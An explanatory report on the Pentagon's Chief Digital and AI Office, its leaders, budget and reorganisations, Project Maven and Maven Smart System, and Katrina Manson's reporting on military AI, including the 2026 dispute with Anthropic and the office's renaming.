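# Katrina Manson on the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and the bureaucracy of military AI

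## What is the Pentagon's AI office, and how does Katrina Manson report on it?

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the US Department of Defense's central office for data and artificial intelligence. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks set it up in February 2022 by merging four smaller teams. CDAO also refers to the official who heads it. The office writes policy on data and AI, runs some of the department's shared software, and is responsible for moving AI from trials into everyday use. It became the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

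Katrina Manson covers emerging technology and national security for Bloomberg News. Her book *Project Maven* (2026) is a history of the Pentagon's best-known AI programme. Her work deals mainly with the officers, officials and companies behind Maven, and the CDAO has a smaller part in it. Most of what the public knows about the office's founding and legal powers comes from official memos and other reporters.

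Project Maven began in April 2017, when Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, approved a small team to apply computer vision (software that picks out objects in images) to video from military drones. The US was filming far more than its analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran the team day to day until late 2021, at first under Jack Shanahan, an Air Force general. In public the aim was to sort footage. Manson told The Wire China that founders of the project had told her they had always had targeting in mind, though for several years even internal discussions avoided the word. The project's main product is Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data company Palantir. It puts intelligence feeds on one digital map, uses AI to suggest targets and helps match them to weapons. Manson counts more than 150 data feeds and the work of more than fifty companies in the platform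 in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from the book. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, took over most of the original project, while the platform is under the CDAO.

### Four teams become one

Maven led directly to the oldest idea behind the CDAO, a single AI centre for the whole department. Shanahan told the story in Atkinson and Whisman's 2021 podcast *AI and Defense Innovation, With Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan*. Maven served only the intelligence side of the Pentagon, and Congress and the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, wanted the same approach everywhere else. In June 2018 the Pentagon founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to put working systems into use, with Shanahan as its first director. He said the department was already doing excellent AI research but had nothing that Maven could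 field within a year. The JAIC worked on healthcare and back-office tasks as well as military ones, began planning AI training for the workforce, and had a unit that tried to find out how China's armed forces were using AI.

The Defense Digital Service was a small group of software specialists with commercial experience whom the Pentagon could send to urgent projects. It had a direct line to the secretary's office, and its charter let it ask for waivers from department rules that hindered its work. The chief data officer set policy on how the department's many parts store and share data. Advana, short for "Advancing Analytics", was a data platform in the office of the comptroller, the Pentagon's chief financial officer. It gathered financial records that the department needed for its audit.

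Hicks announced the merger on 8 December 2021. In her order, attached to the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), she praised the progress many parts of the department had made but called for "stronger alignment and synchronization". The new office would replace the JAIC, as Federal News Network's *Pentagon to reshuffle leadership roles for AI, data, digital services* (2021) noted, while the Defense Digital Service would keep its identity but gain a supervisor between it and the secretary's office. The December order did not mention Advana. Hicks added it in the February memo, so early accounts describe three offices and later ones, such as DefenseScoop's *CDAO launches new role to improve management, business functions*, describe four.

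A 2019 law required the Pentagon's chief data officer to report through its chief information officer, who runs its networks and computing. Hicks could therefore move the data officer's staff into the CDAO but not the officer, and she told the new office to draft a bill to fix the problem. By November 2024, the head of the CDAO also held the title of chief data officer.

In Tadjdeh's *Pentagon Shakes Up AI, Digital Bureaucracies*, two people who knew the old arrangement described the "alignment" in only slightly less vague terms. David Spirk, the chief data officer, said the change "knocks down some bureaucratic walls" by putting everyone under one vision. Shanahan, by then retired, said the three organisations faced the same problems in software, data and AI but did not always work together. His memories of Maven are more concrete. The project needed data to train its AI models, but the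 Pentagon's data was scattered across unconnected systems, so Maven sent people out in pickup trucks to collect video tapes. After 2018, one office was building AI, another was writing the rules for data, and the comptroller was running a large data platform for his own purposes. John Sherman, the chief information officer and the CDAO's first acting head, promised "end-to-end" cohesion, from collecting data to analysing it, according to The Watch's *U.S. Defense Department moves closer to digital cohesion*.

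Most of these people had a stake in the reform. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, did not, but it also saw a coordination problem. GAO (2022) recommended that the Pentagon issue guidance on who was responsible for what when its parts worked together on AI, and the Pentagon agreed. In June 2023, sixteen months after the CDAO opened, GAO still found no department-wide guidance on buying AI and warned of a "fragmented approach", Inside Defense reported. This is not very surprising, because Hicks had merged four central teams and most of the Pentagon's AI projects were elsewhere.

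### Whom the office answered to, and whom it could command

The new chief reported directly to Hicks and, through her, to the secretary of defense. This was a high rank for an office of its size, equal to that of the Pentagon's other principal staff assistants. Since August 2025, however, the office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who is the department's chief technology officer (Vincent, 2025).

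The offices merged into the CDAO gave it a legal right of access to all the department's data, the JAIC's authority to sign its own contracts, special hiring rules, and the Defense Digital Service's right to request waivers and receive answers from other offices by set deadlines. A second memo issued the same day, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), divided responsibilities between the CDAO and the rest of the headquarters. The chief information officer kept cloud computing, networks and cybersecurity. The under secretary for research and engineering kept AI policy from basic research up to developmental prototypes, and the CDAO took over from the operational prototype onwards. The CDAO also led policy on responsible AI and on AI assurance, the work of checking that a system does what it should. Because it took over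 Advana, it had to keep supplying the comptroller with financial data and make sure that the platform itself passed audit.

Hicks wanted a formal charter ready for her approval by June 2022, but the charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), took effect only in November 2024. Its list of authorities begins broadly, allowing the CDAO to exercise the secretary's own authority within its assigned area except where law or presidential order forbids it. The surrounding clauses are much narrower. The CDAO has "authority, direction, and control" over its own deputy, its own acquisition executive and any other posts it creates with the resources it receives. To assign a task to an Army or Navy official in a policy document, it must go through that service's civilian secretary. For combatant commands, which run military operations, it must coordinate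 with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Other parts of the department must "coordinate" with it on AI, and it "informs" the chief information officer's review of their technology budgets.

So the office could write a standard that applied to an Air Force project, offer the project a shared tool, or pick a successful system and help spread it. The charter gives it no express power to cancel the project or take its funds.

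Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) gives figures for AI projects from an April 2021 inventory that Congress had required of the JAIC: 215 in the Navy, which ranked second, 80 in the Air Force, 33 in the Marine Corps, and about 125 in the combatant commands and other defence bodies. These figures were too low because the inventory left out classified projects and any that the services paid for from their operations and maintenance accounts. The Pentagon could not yet track AI spending in that detail. In the book excerpt, Manson puts the number of Pentagon AI projects besides Maven at eight hundred.

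### How Manson reports

Manson spent a dozen years covering business, investment and politics in African countries, including a period as the Financial Times's East Africa correspondent. She writes that this taught her to judge how far policy is from reality. In 2017, the year Maven started, she became the paper's US foreign policy and defence correspondent. She moved to Bloomberg in 2022 and says she was already looking into military AI when the release of ChatGPT that November drew wider interest.

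The first major result of Manson's reporting was a February 2024 magazine article on Maven Smart System, a name she had not known when she began. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the article's opening, which describes a 2020 exercise at an Army base in North Carolina. Software scanned satellite pictures and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps checked the choice and agreed, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson recalled visiting the corps around 2023 and seeing an unclassified demonstration of the platform.

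People kept telling Manson that she could not tell the story without Cukor and that he would never talk. Persuading him took almost a year. At their first meeting, in mid-2024 at the New York bank where he now works, he hardly let her take notes. After that they spoke every Friday for a year. He explained what he had wanted and why, but she says he never gave her operational details, so she had to learn from others what the algorithms did in Somalia or Ukraine.

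Katrina Manson's *Project Maven* (W. W. Norton, 2026) draws on more than 200 interviews with insiders and opponents, according to the publisher. She also used documents, including a 2017 draft paper in which Cukor argued that government should help venture capitalists make money from their investments. She found Whiplash, a programme to turn jet skis into armed autonomous boats, in Navy budget papers. The name later disappeared from the papers, but she identified what seems to be the same programme by matching the details.

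Manson says she reports this way because people were arguing about AI in war without concrete examples. She wanted to know what an algorithm had found and whether the soldier in front of the screen had used it. She is also cautious with numbers. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said it struck a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. Manson has separately reported that Central Command was using Maven Smart System, but she told Hendrix that the pace "doesn't have to be because of AI".

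### What secrecy keeps out of reach

Much of this cannot be checked from outside. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Kraus (2026) points out that Maven's budget is classified. The project has also been exempt from reporters' requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which opens government records to the public. The exemption began soon after Google's part in Maven became a national controversy in 2018.

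In the book, Manson writes that computer vision raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from fewer than a hundred to a thousand, and that large language models then raised it to five thousand. Her source for the first increase is an NGA official whom she does not name in the excerpt. The figures describe how many targets the military could hit, not how many it did, and the public has no test results or spending records to check them against. Many of her other sources are also anonymous, including a former member of the command that runs the most secret special operations.

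Independent research only partly corroborates Manson's reporting. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven Smart System through a series of exercises. It supports Manson's account of the corps's central role but omits the details of the system and its use as unfit to publish. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a conversation with a former Pentagon adviser, Manson said that without concrete examples outsiders cannot know whether the military is moving too fast.

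Kraus also wonders whether Manson sometimes received "a curated view of Maven", since the leaders of military projects usually try to control what the public hears. But he calls her tone "consistently neutral and journalistic" and credits her with setting out conflicting views so that readers can judge. Manson herself told Hendrix that she does not share the US military's position and aims to be as balanced as she can.

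A neutral tone does not rule out curated sources, because a fair reporter can still hear only what people choose to tell her. The book also includes much that embarrasses the programme, which is better evidence that it is not a publicity exercise. Special operators in Somalia found the first algorithms useless and disconnected them, and even after the software had begun to help, more than half of its detections were wrong. A subtler bias seems more likely, because Manson's closest sources built Maven and many saw themselves as renegades inside the Pentagon. Their stories of obstruction by other offices therefore come from one side of the dispute.

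The office has also become harder to study lately. A February 2025 organisation chart is public, and earlier versions of the office's website named more officials. Vincent found that by late November 2026 the site listed only the chief, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes. An anonymous source told her that the Army colonel in charge of Maven Smart System had left that post, and Pentagon spokespeople would not say who now held it.

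## How have the office's leaders, money and rank changed?

Between February 2022 and January 2026 the CDAO had seven heads, three of them acting. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, was its first head, in an acting capacity. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon then hired Craig Martell from the ride-hailing company Lyft, where he was head of machine learning. He had done similar work at LinkedIn and Dropbox. In a 2023 interview carried by Newsday, he said the office's job was to "scale decision advantage", Pentagon jargon for helping its people decide better and faster than an opponent.

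### Martell and the language models

Martell had been in the job for only a few months when ChatGPT came out. He worried publicly that such systems could deceive people and spread disinformation, but in July 2023 Bloomberg reported that the CDAO was testing five large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with some unnamed allies. According to ACM TechNews' summary of the story, *U.S. Military Takes Generative AI Out for a Spin* (2023), the testers gave the models classified operational information and asked for help planning a military response to a growing crisis, mainly in the Indo-Pacific. Matthew Strohmeyer, an Air Force colonel, called one test "highly successful" and "very fast", though he did not think the technology was ready for regular use. No scores were published, so "highly successful" is only his opinion. The Pentagon did not name the models, but according to OODA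 Loop's summary, the company Scale AI said its Donovan system was one of them. Manson probably wrote the Bloomberg story, but neither summary names the reporter.

Manson definitely conducted the interview Martell gave two months later, in which he said that the Pentagon wanted to use AI safely and needed companies to be more open about their software. *Pentagon urges AI companies to share more about their technology* (2023), a news agency's version of the interview, gives his reasons. Companies were offering language models without explaining how they had built them, what they were good or bad at, or whether they were biased. To the Pentagon, this was like "found alien technology". Martell wanted enough information for the department to "feel comfortable and safe" with the models, and he thought companies could provide it without giving up their intellectual property. He was also bothered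 that so few organisations could afford to build such models.

Martell was asking as a customer, and he made several similar requests. When the Pentagon published a new data and AI strategy in November 2023, he said the hardest part would be getting technology companies to work together and share data, according to Defense One's *DOD's new AI and data strategy gives industry a challenge* (2023). In February 2024 he gathered AI specialists in Washington and told them "We really need your help", The Washington Times (2024) reported. He also admitted at the gathering that the Pentagon had been "too quiet" about its problems and what it wanted from industry.

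### Plumb, Matty and a shrinking staff

Radha Plumb took over on 9 April 2024, according to her official CDAO biography. She had been deputy to the Pentagon under secretary who oversees buying and maintaining equipment. Clark (2024) reported in *DOD's AI Chief Aims to Build on Long Strides in Delivering Capabilities* that Plumb's stated aim was to mature and sustain what the office had already started, including Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). CJADC2 is an effort to let commanders from all the services work from the same data. The office also introduced Open DAGIR, a new way of buying software from a range of suppliers on common data standards, and lists it on its timeline for 2024 and 2025.

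Plumb later wrote that CJADC2 had gone from wide criticism to a basic working version in eighteen months, and to worldwide use six months after that. She was a former chief describing her own office, and much of the credit for the first version belongs to Martell, who was still in charge when Hicks announced it in February 2024.

She left in mid-January 2025, and her deputy, Margie Palmieri, ran the office until April. The Trump administration's first permanent choice was Douglas Matty, a West Point graduate with a doctorate from MIT and a thirty-year Army career. He had founded the Army's AI Integration Center and led it from 2020 to 2022, according to DefenseScoop's *Former Army AI leader tapped as Pentagon's next CDAO* (2025).

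Senior leaders and technical staff were already leaving in large numbers. A CDAO official told MeriTalk that the office planned to abolish its chief technology officer's directorate in the 2026 budget as part of a department-wide efficiency drive. In July 2025, the office announced contracts with leading American AI companies, including Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models (CDAO statement, 2025). These contracts turned out to be more important than anything else from Matty's time.

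### The move to research and engineering

On 14 August 2025 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, put the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael, a former Uber executive, had arrived at the Pentagon in May. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* (2025) reports that the order gave Michael 60 days to write an AI strategy for the department, three months to propose changes to the CDAO's nine-month-old charter, and 120 days to recommend a future for Advana and Maven Smart System.

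Feinberg's memo presented the change as a way to bring research, engineering and use in the field closer together under one official. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, calls it "an effective demotion". The JAIC had started in 2018 under the chief information officer, and Hicks had its successor report directly to the deputy secretary because she wanted an "empowered" office. Feinberg's order again put an official between the office and the deputy secretary.

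In comments to Breaking Defense, Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, objected mainly that the armed forces would conclude that AI "isn't a priority", whatever the intention. He also noticed that the memo did not mention the office's ties to the combatant commands, which had tested and used its software.

Plumb and Michael Horowitz, who had been a Pentagon policy official under Biden, wrote in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025) that the department already had plenty of promising AI trials but was failing to spread them. They argued that an office equal in rank to research and engineering could push trials into everyday use. If the office were under research and engineering, its plans would have to pass through the same slow administrative and budget process that had held AI back before, and officers would keep thinking of AI as an experiment.

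A former official who spoke anonymously to Breaking Defense was less sure. The official said that every service now had its own AI unit, and welcomed the move if it meant that AI was becoming a normal part of the Pentagon's work, but still found a research office a strange home for something that needed to spread quickly. Horowitz said the result would depend on whether AI had reached "escape velocity within the services". Much of the disagreement was therefore about how far adoption had progressed by 2025, and nobody involved offered a measurement.

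The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, had also once reported to research and engineering, and senior officials said the arrangement "impeded its influence". Congress then ordered its director to report directly to the secretary. The Congressional Research Service suggested that lawmakers might consider the same for the CDAO. Instead, in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth "operationally aligned" the innovation unit under Michael too, according to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that he liked the reasoning but expected "friction ahead".

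Michael answered the critics by saying that the old office had not delivered. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025), he said it had some great engineers, but many of them left because it "wasn't moving to capability". He was trying to replace them while competing with private companies that paid far more, and he called and interviewed candidates on "recruiting Tuesdays". But DefenseScoop's *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale* links the departures to Trump's campaign to cut the federal workforce. The timing fits that explanation better, since the wave of departures began with the new administration. Michael also conceded that he knew the office's earlier history only from outside. Frustration and private salaries may well have contributed to the departures.

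Michael also argued that the office's purpose had changed because the AI market had changed. When Hicks created the office, few people used AI in daily life. By late 2025 four companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and Michael wanted the CDAO to adapt their products for office work, intelligence and warfighting. The office's structure came to match this plan. Its February 2025 organisation chart had deputies for "scaled capabilities" and for "acquisition and assurance", but in 2026 its website listed deputies for warfighting, intelligence and enterprise.

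Andrew Mapes, the principal deputy, gave the most direct reply to the warning that AI would be buried. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), he said the move had made AI "more prominent". The CDAO no longer had to run its own business office and could concentrate on getting software to users. Mapes works for Michael, so he could hardly have said otherwise in public. But he could point to GenAI.mil, a website offering commercial AI tools to most of the Pentagon's workforce, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025, four months after the move. The CDAO was also working with Indo-Pacific Command on AI agents for targeting, so at least one of the ties that Shanahan worried about had survived.

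The critics seem to have been right about the office but, so far, wrong about AI. The Pentagon's leaders paid more attention to AI after August 2025 than before, but Michael now held more of the power to promote it. In January 2026 Hegseth created a "barrier removal SWAT team" in Michael's office, with the power to waive any requirement not set by law and take disputes to the deputy secretary. In 2022 the CDAO had inherited the Defense Digital Service's right to ask for such waivers.

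### Stanley and the replacement of Claude

Matty left in December 2025, after eight months, to work on Golden Dome, Trump's missile defence project. Mapes filled in until January, when Hegseth named Cameron Stanley as the next chief in a speech at a SpaceX site in Texas. Stanley came from Amazon Web Services, but he had run the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2021 and 2022 and then served as chief data officer for the under secretary in charge of intelligence, according to CDAO's *Cameron Stanley*.

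Hegseth's instructions were mostly about speed. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official account of the speech, that Stanley had 30 days to define measures of how fast AI was reaching users, and then had to report on them at least monthly. Every service had to send the CDAO a catalogue of its data within the same 30 days. The office also got seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil; Swarm Forge, on humans working with machines; and Agent Network, which was to put AI agents into command systems such as Maven Smart System.

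Hegseth also redefined responsible AI, a policy area that belonged to the CDAO, as truthful systems used securely and within the law. He added, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars."

Within weeks the Pentagon was in a public fight over that principle. According to eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*, Anthropic wanted the military to commit not to use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted no such limits. Around the end of February Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and moved to drop it as a supplier. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Michael led the negotiations for the Pentagon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Turns to Ex-Uber Executive in Anthropic Feud Over AI* (2026).

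Stanley was responsible for replacing the software. In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (17 March 2026), he said that even starting to move away from the Anthropic products used in operations against Iran would take more than a month. Engineers had begun work on several other language models, which the Pentagon wanted to run in "government-owned environments". The story has no byline, so it is safer to credit the reporting to Bloomberg than to Manson.

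But the military had come to depend on Claude. Maven Smart System relied heavily on it for classified operations against Iran, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a reprint of a later Bloomberg story that also has no byline. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Anthropic's products. Martin (2026) reported for the German broadcaster DW, in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, that the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other companies on 1 May for AI on classified networks.

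It had also been comparing rival models since early March. The testers were 25 "power users" in five regional commands who already used the department's AI tools heavily. They tried models from OpenAI, Google and others and found that each responded differently to the same prompt, so each needed its own wording to do well. A senior official told Bloomberg that resistance to leaving Anthropic had been weaker than expected. The official gave no scores or rankings, and the tests ran on a platform separate from Maven Smart System. They could show which models a small group of experienced users liked, but not whether one could replace Claude inside Maven during a war.

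In GZERO Media's *The Anthropic-Pentagon fallout, explained* (2026), Manson judges the dispute to have been partly performative, though people on either side might reject that view. Her interview with Martell shows that in 2023 the head of the CDAO was asking companies for information so that the Pentagon could decide whether to trust their models. By 2026 the models were being used in a war, and the secretary and Michael were handling the dispute over who could limit their use, while the head of the CDAO handled the engineering.

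### The budget

The office's money is harder to follow than its leadership because it comes through several budget lines. *Breaking Down the DOD's Chief Digital & AI Office Budget for FY25* (Martin, 2025), an article in the trade publication Executive Gov, gives a figure of $139.9 million for fiscal year 2025. This cannot cover everything the office managed, because HigherGov's *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities*, part of a commercial database of budget records, shows a $222.9 million request that year for the command-and-control work the CDAO led.

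The 2026 figures are less clear. A research line called CDAO Activities fell to zero in the Pentagon's request, according to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*. The office kept running, so it must have had other funding. A likely source is a $582.6 million line for shared AI tools and prototypes, described in HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities*. The line's purpose is very close to the CDAO's, but the database lists only the Office of the Secretary of Defense as its manager, so the money may not all be for the CDAO. All the HigherGov figures are requests, and Congress can approve more or less. The Pentagon's official list, the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025), covers only research, development and testing, so it would not show the office's full cost either.

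The office's funds are easy to confuse with the Pentagon's much larger request for AI and autonomy as a whole. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) reported that this larger request came to $13.4 billion for 2026, the first year the department gave the field its own budget line. About 70% of it, $9.4 billion, was for aerial drones. The Alpha-1 request equals roughly 4% of the total.

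Manson has not reported a dispute over the CDAO's own budget. But one aim of Feinberg's August 2025 memo was to clarify who would look after and pay for the department's main AI platforms in the long run.

### A new name

The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) on 13 November, under an order Trump signed in September 2026. The order covers federal agencies' correspondence, reports, websites and job titles. Trump and his staff suggested that the new term would commit the government to developing the technology faster than America's adversaries.

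Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, and the renaming did not mean that one had been built. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts found the new term more aspirational than accurate. The order did not change the law either, and Vincent points out that existing AI rules stay as they are unless Congress passes new legislation.

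Renaming the office changed little in practice. It got a logo, new social media accounts and a new web address, SI.mil, and planned to change the name across the department's systems over the following weeks. Its programmes, contracts and partnerships continued, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which reproduces much of the announcement. In the announcement, Stanley said the Pentagon had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". That was already true of the CDAO before November, because Maven Smart System was in use in a war.

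The redesign of the website may matter more. It removed the names of the directors of Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform (the new name for Advana), the chief of staff, and the deputies for warfighting, intelligence, enterprise and policy. As Vincent describes it, the executive order dealt with terminology, which would not require an agency to hide its staff. Her anonymous source said that several senior posts were empty, which could also explain the short list, but the Pentagon has not given a reason. Savan Kong, the department's first chief experience officer, told her that reorganising was normal for a new team, but "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail".

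## Who controls Project Maven, and how did its team get past the bureaucracy?

NGA and the CDAO have shared control of Maven since 2023, though until 2026 the CDAO depended on NGA to administer Maven Smart System. Before 2023, Maven was a small team under the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence. Manson's account of Maven's fights with other offices relies mainly on Cukor and the people around him.

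### What the team was up against

Military headquarters usually separate the intelligence staff, who work out where the enemy is, from the operations staff, who plan and carry out attacks. Cukor, an intelligence officer, had seen the results in Afghanistan. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor was trying to track roadside bombs, the main killer of American troops, with analogue records and outdated software. He and a young Marine once took a computer server to Kandahar by helicopter, but it was only useful there for heating.

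Maven had the same problem because it belonged to intelligence, while targeting belongs to operations. Manson thinks much of Cukor's fight was to bypass the intelligence organisations and give AI directly to operators, which Maven Smart System does. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), which covers a speech by CDAO chief Cameron Stanley, also traces the platform to an effort to bridge intelligence and operations.

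The Pentagon's buying rules were another obstacle. They suited tanks and ships, which the department develops, then produces, then maintains. Companies keep changing their software, so it does not fit this sequence. Cukor believed people had to stop focusing mainly on big pieces of equipment, and Manson told The Wire China that he was prepared to stake his career on this belief.

*AI is a tool for the American worker, not his replacement* says that Cukor "infuriated the acquisition community", the officials who do the Pentagon's buying. The article comes from *Mobilize*, a 2026 book that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, wrote with Madeline Hart. According to the book, Cukor got round the rules by using broad agency announcements, a flexible form of contracting, to treat software as permanently in development, so that companies could keep updating it. The companies kept the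 rights to their core products, and the government got the rights to what they set up on top of those products for Maven. Palantir benefited from this arrangement, so Sankar is hardly a neutral judge of it.

Maven's team also had to get its algorithms through security checks. Before software can run on a military network, an official has to accept the risks and grant an "authority to operate". Maven started before the department had moved much of its work to the cloud, so the team had to install its algorithms on older systems, each with many safeguards and internal checks. The problem remained after Cukor left. In September 2026 Stanley called the approvals one of the "clear bottlenecks" that are very hard to get around, and said that going from a public call for proposals to permission to operate could take 18 months. His office was trying out AI to speed up the approvals.

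Project Maven's shortage of data was mostly a bureaucratic problem. The Pentagon had several years of drone footage, but much of it was sitting in cupboards and would not work with current systems. The team therefore needed new footage, including video from helicopters, and had to persuade each group that owned some to let it collect a steady supply. People on the project told Manson that these permissions were among its achievements. Volunteers from the armed services were the first to label the objects in the images, but they were inconsistent and sometimes got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial firms took over with mixed results, and NGA now has a contract worth about $700 million for labelling alone.

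The team could not make a command use its software, even when the software worked. The best example is Indo-Pacific Command, which would run a war with China. Robert Work had started Maven largely because of China's military rise, yet Manson found that the team had "enormous difficulty" persuading this command to use AI. This surprised her, but she attributes it at least partly to the command having its own contractors and programmes, and to Maven not being the only attempt to put all of a commander's data on one map.

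Indo-Pacific Command eventually accepted Maven. It was one of the first five commands that Palantir named as users when the company won a $480 million contract for Maven Smart System in May 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). That was seven years after the project began, and Cukor had always told Manson that it would take twenty years to change the military's bureaucracy and culture.

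### Law, policy and friends

Cukor's rule for dealing with other offices was "If it breaks the law, don't do it." He was less concerned about breaking policy. Manson says some of Cukor's team described themselves as cutting corners wherever they could.

This distinction gave the team a lot of freedom, because much of what slows down a Pentagon project is policy. But some of the department's main safeguards are policy too, including its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The corner-cutting Manson described to Hendrix involved getting algorithms onto military systems, which is much less serious than ignoring that requirement.

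When the armed services would not cooperate, the team turned to people it already knew. The first algorithms went to Somalia because one member knew a commander there and because a failure there would upset fewer people in Washington. After the analysts stopped using the software, Maven sent someone who understood their work to sit with them. This person was in effect free labour, and gradually persuaded them to try the algorithms again and help adjust how the detections appeared on screen.

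Cukor drove his own people hard as well. Manson writes in the book excerpt that his name became a verb, and that "getting Cukor-ed" meant being told to work as intensely as he did. Many of his critics were on the team. Some who hated him then now call that period one of the best times of their lives.

His methods helped Maven survive, but they depended on him and his contacts. They worked much better for getting software into one base in Somalia than for getting an entire command to adopt it, train people on it and pay for it every year.

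### Google leaves and Palantir arrives

Cukor's first choice was Google, not Palantir. He hoped to work with its AI laboratory, DeepMind, which did not reply, and then with its research group Google Brain, which was not interested. Google Cloud was looking for customers and took the work. It was to supply computer vision and a digital map overlaid with intelligence, something like a Google Earth for war.

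When Google decided not to renew its contract after the employee protests of 2018, Cukor called Aki Jain, an early Palantir engineer, and flew out to make his pitch. Palantir was reluctant because it wanted to analyse the data, while Cukor was asking for a user interface. He persuaded the company, and over about six months it built a pilot of what became Maven Smart System, in competition with several others, some of which dropped out.

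People in the Pentagon accused Cukor of favouring Palantir and helping it win more contracts. He strongly denies this, and as Manson understands it, no investigation upheld the accusation. Sankar and Hart call the inspector general reports that followed him "unfounded but unrelenting", but Sankar works for Palantir.

Manson found evidence for both sides. Cukor had known Palantir since about 2009 and had used its software in Afghanistan. While Palantir was building the platform, he spent hours at its offices on Friday nights. He also told the company that people in the department found it arrogant, after which Jain went on what he called a "listening tour" and others called an apology tour. Manson thinks Cukor probably always expected Palantir to win. On the other hand, he had tried to get Google first, and when he left the Marines he went to work for a bank rather than Palantir.

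A close relationship with a supplier and a firm belief in its product make it harder to believe that the other companies had an equal chance, but they do not prove corruption. Manson told Hendrix that favouritism is difficult to analyse after the fact, and her evidence does not establish whether it occurred here.

Palantir made little money from Maven at first, according to Manson's sources. Some of them said the company had been on its way out of the Defense Department before Maven, though others dispute this. But in May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's $480 million Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion.

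### NGA and the CDAO divide the project

Shanahan led both Maven and the JAIC, but Maven never became part of the JAIC. It stayed with the under secretary for intelligence and was still there when the CDAO absorbed the JAIC in February 2022.

Two months later the Biden administration proposed moving it. Vice Admiral Robert Sharp, then NGA's director, said his agency would take responsibility for "labeled data, AI algorithms, test and evaluation capabilities, and the platform", Breaking Defense (2022) reported. By September the plan was instead to divide the project, according to DefenseScoop's *Amid a high-stakes transition, questions linger about Project Maven's future management* (2022). NGA would take the geospatial intelligence work, such as analysing satellite images. The CDAO would develop the other lines of work until they were ready for another organisation to take over, and would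 finish handing them on by fiscal year 2025. The under secretary for intelligence would oversee the work after the move.

Hicks said in August 2022 that she had also brought members of "the Maven community" into the CDAO because they knew how to connect soldiers in the field with data and AI specialists. She wanted them to build a layer of software that joined different systems together, which is roughly what Maven Smart System does.

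The move then stalled because Congress had not passed a full budget for 2023, and its stopgap bill kept spending level and did not fund new transfers. Margaret Palmieri, the CDAO's deputy chief, called this "the one thing that has prevented the whole transition" (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). NGA did not take over its part until early 2023.

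In *Meet the Gods of AI Warfare*, a book excerpt that Wired published in March 2026, Manson reports that Maven had eight lines of work in the summer of 2025 and that NGA had five of them, including drone video and satellite imagery. The other three were probably the non-geospatial work that the 2022 plan gave to the CDAO. If the CDAO kept to its timetable, it had passed them on by that summer.

The CDAO did hand over other programmes in this way. In CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024), a CDAO official said three projects from the old JAIC were moving to the Marine Corps, the Coast Guard and the Navy, while the CDAO continued to label their data. He did not describe them as part of Maven.

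### Whitworth changes his mind

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth took over NGA from Sharp in June 2022. According to Manson's Wired excerpt, he was sceptical of Maven at first because he suspected it was careless about the principles of targeting. He came to regard it as "important work".

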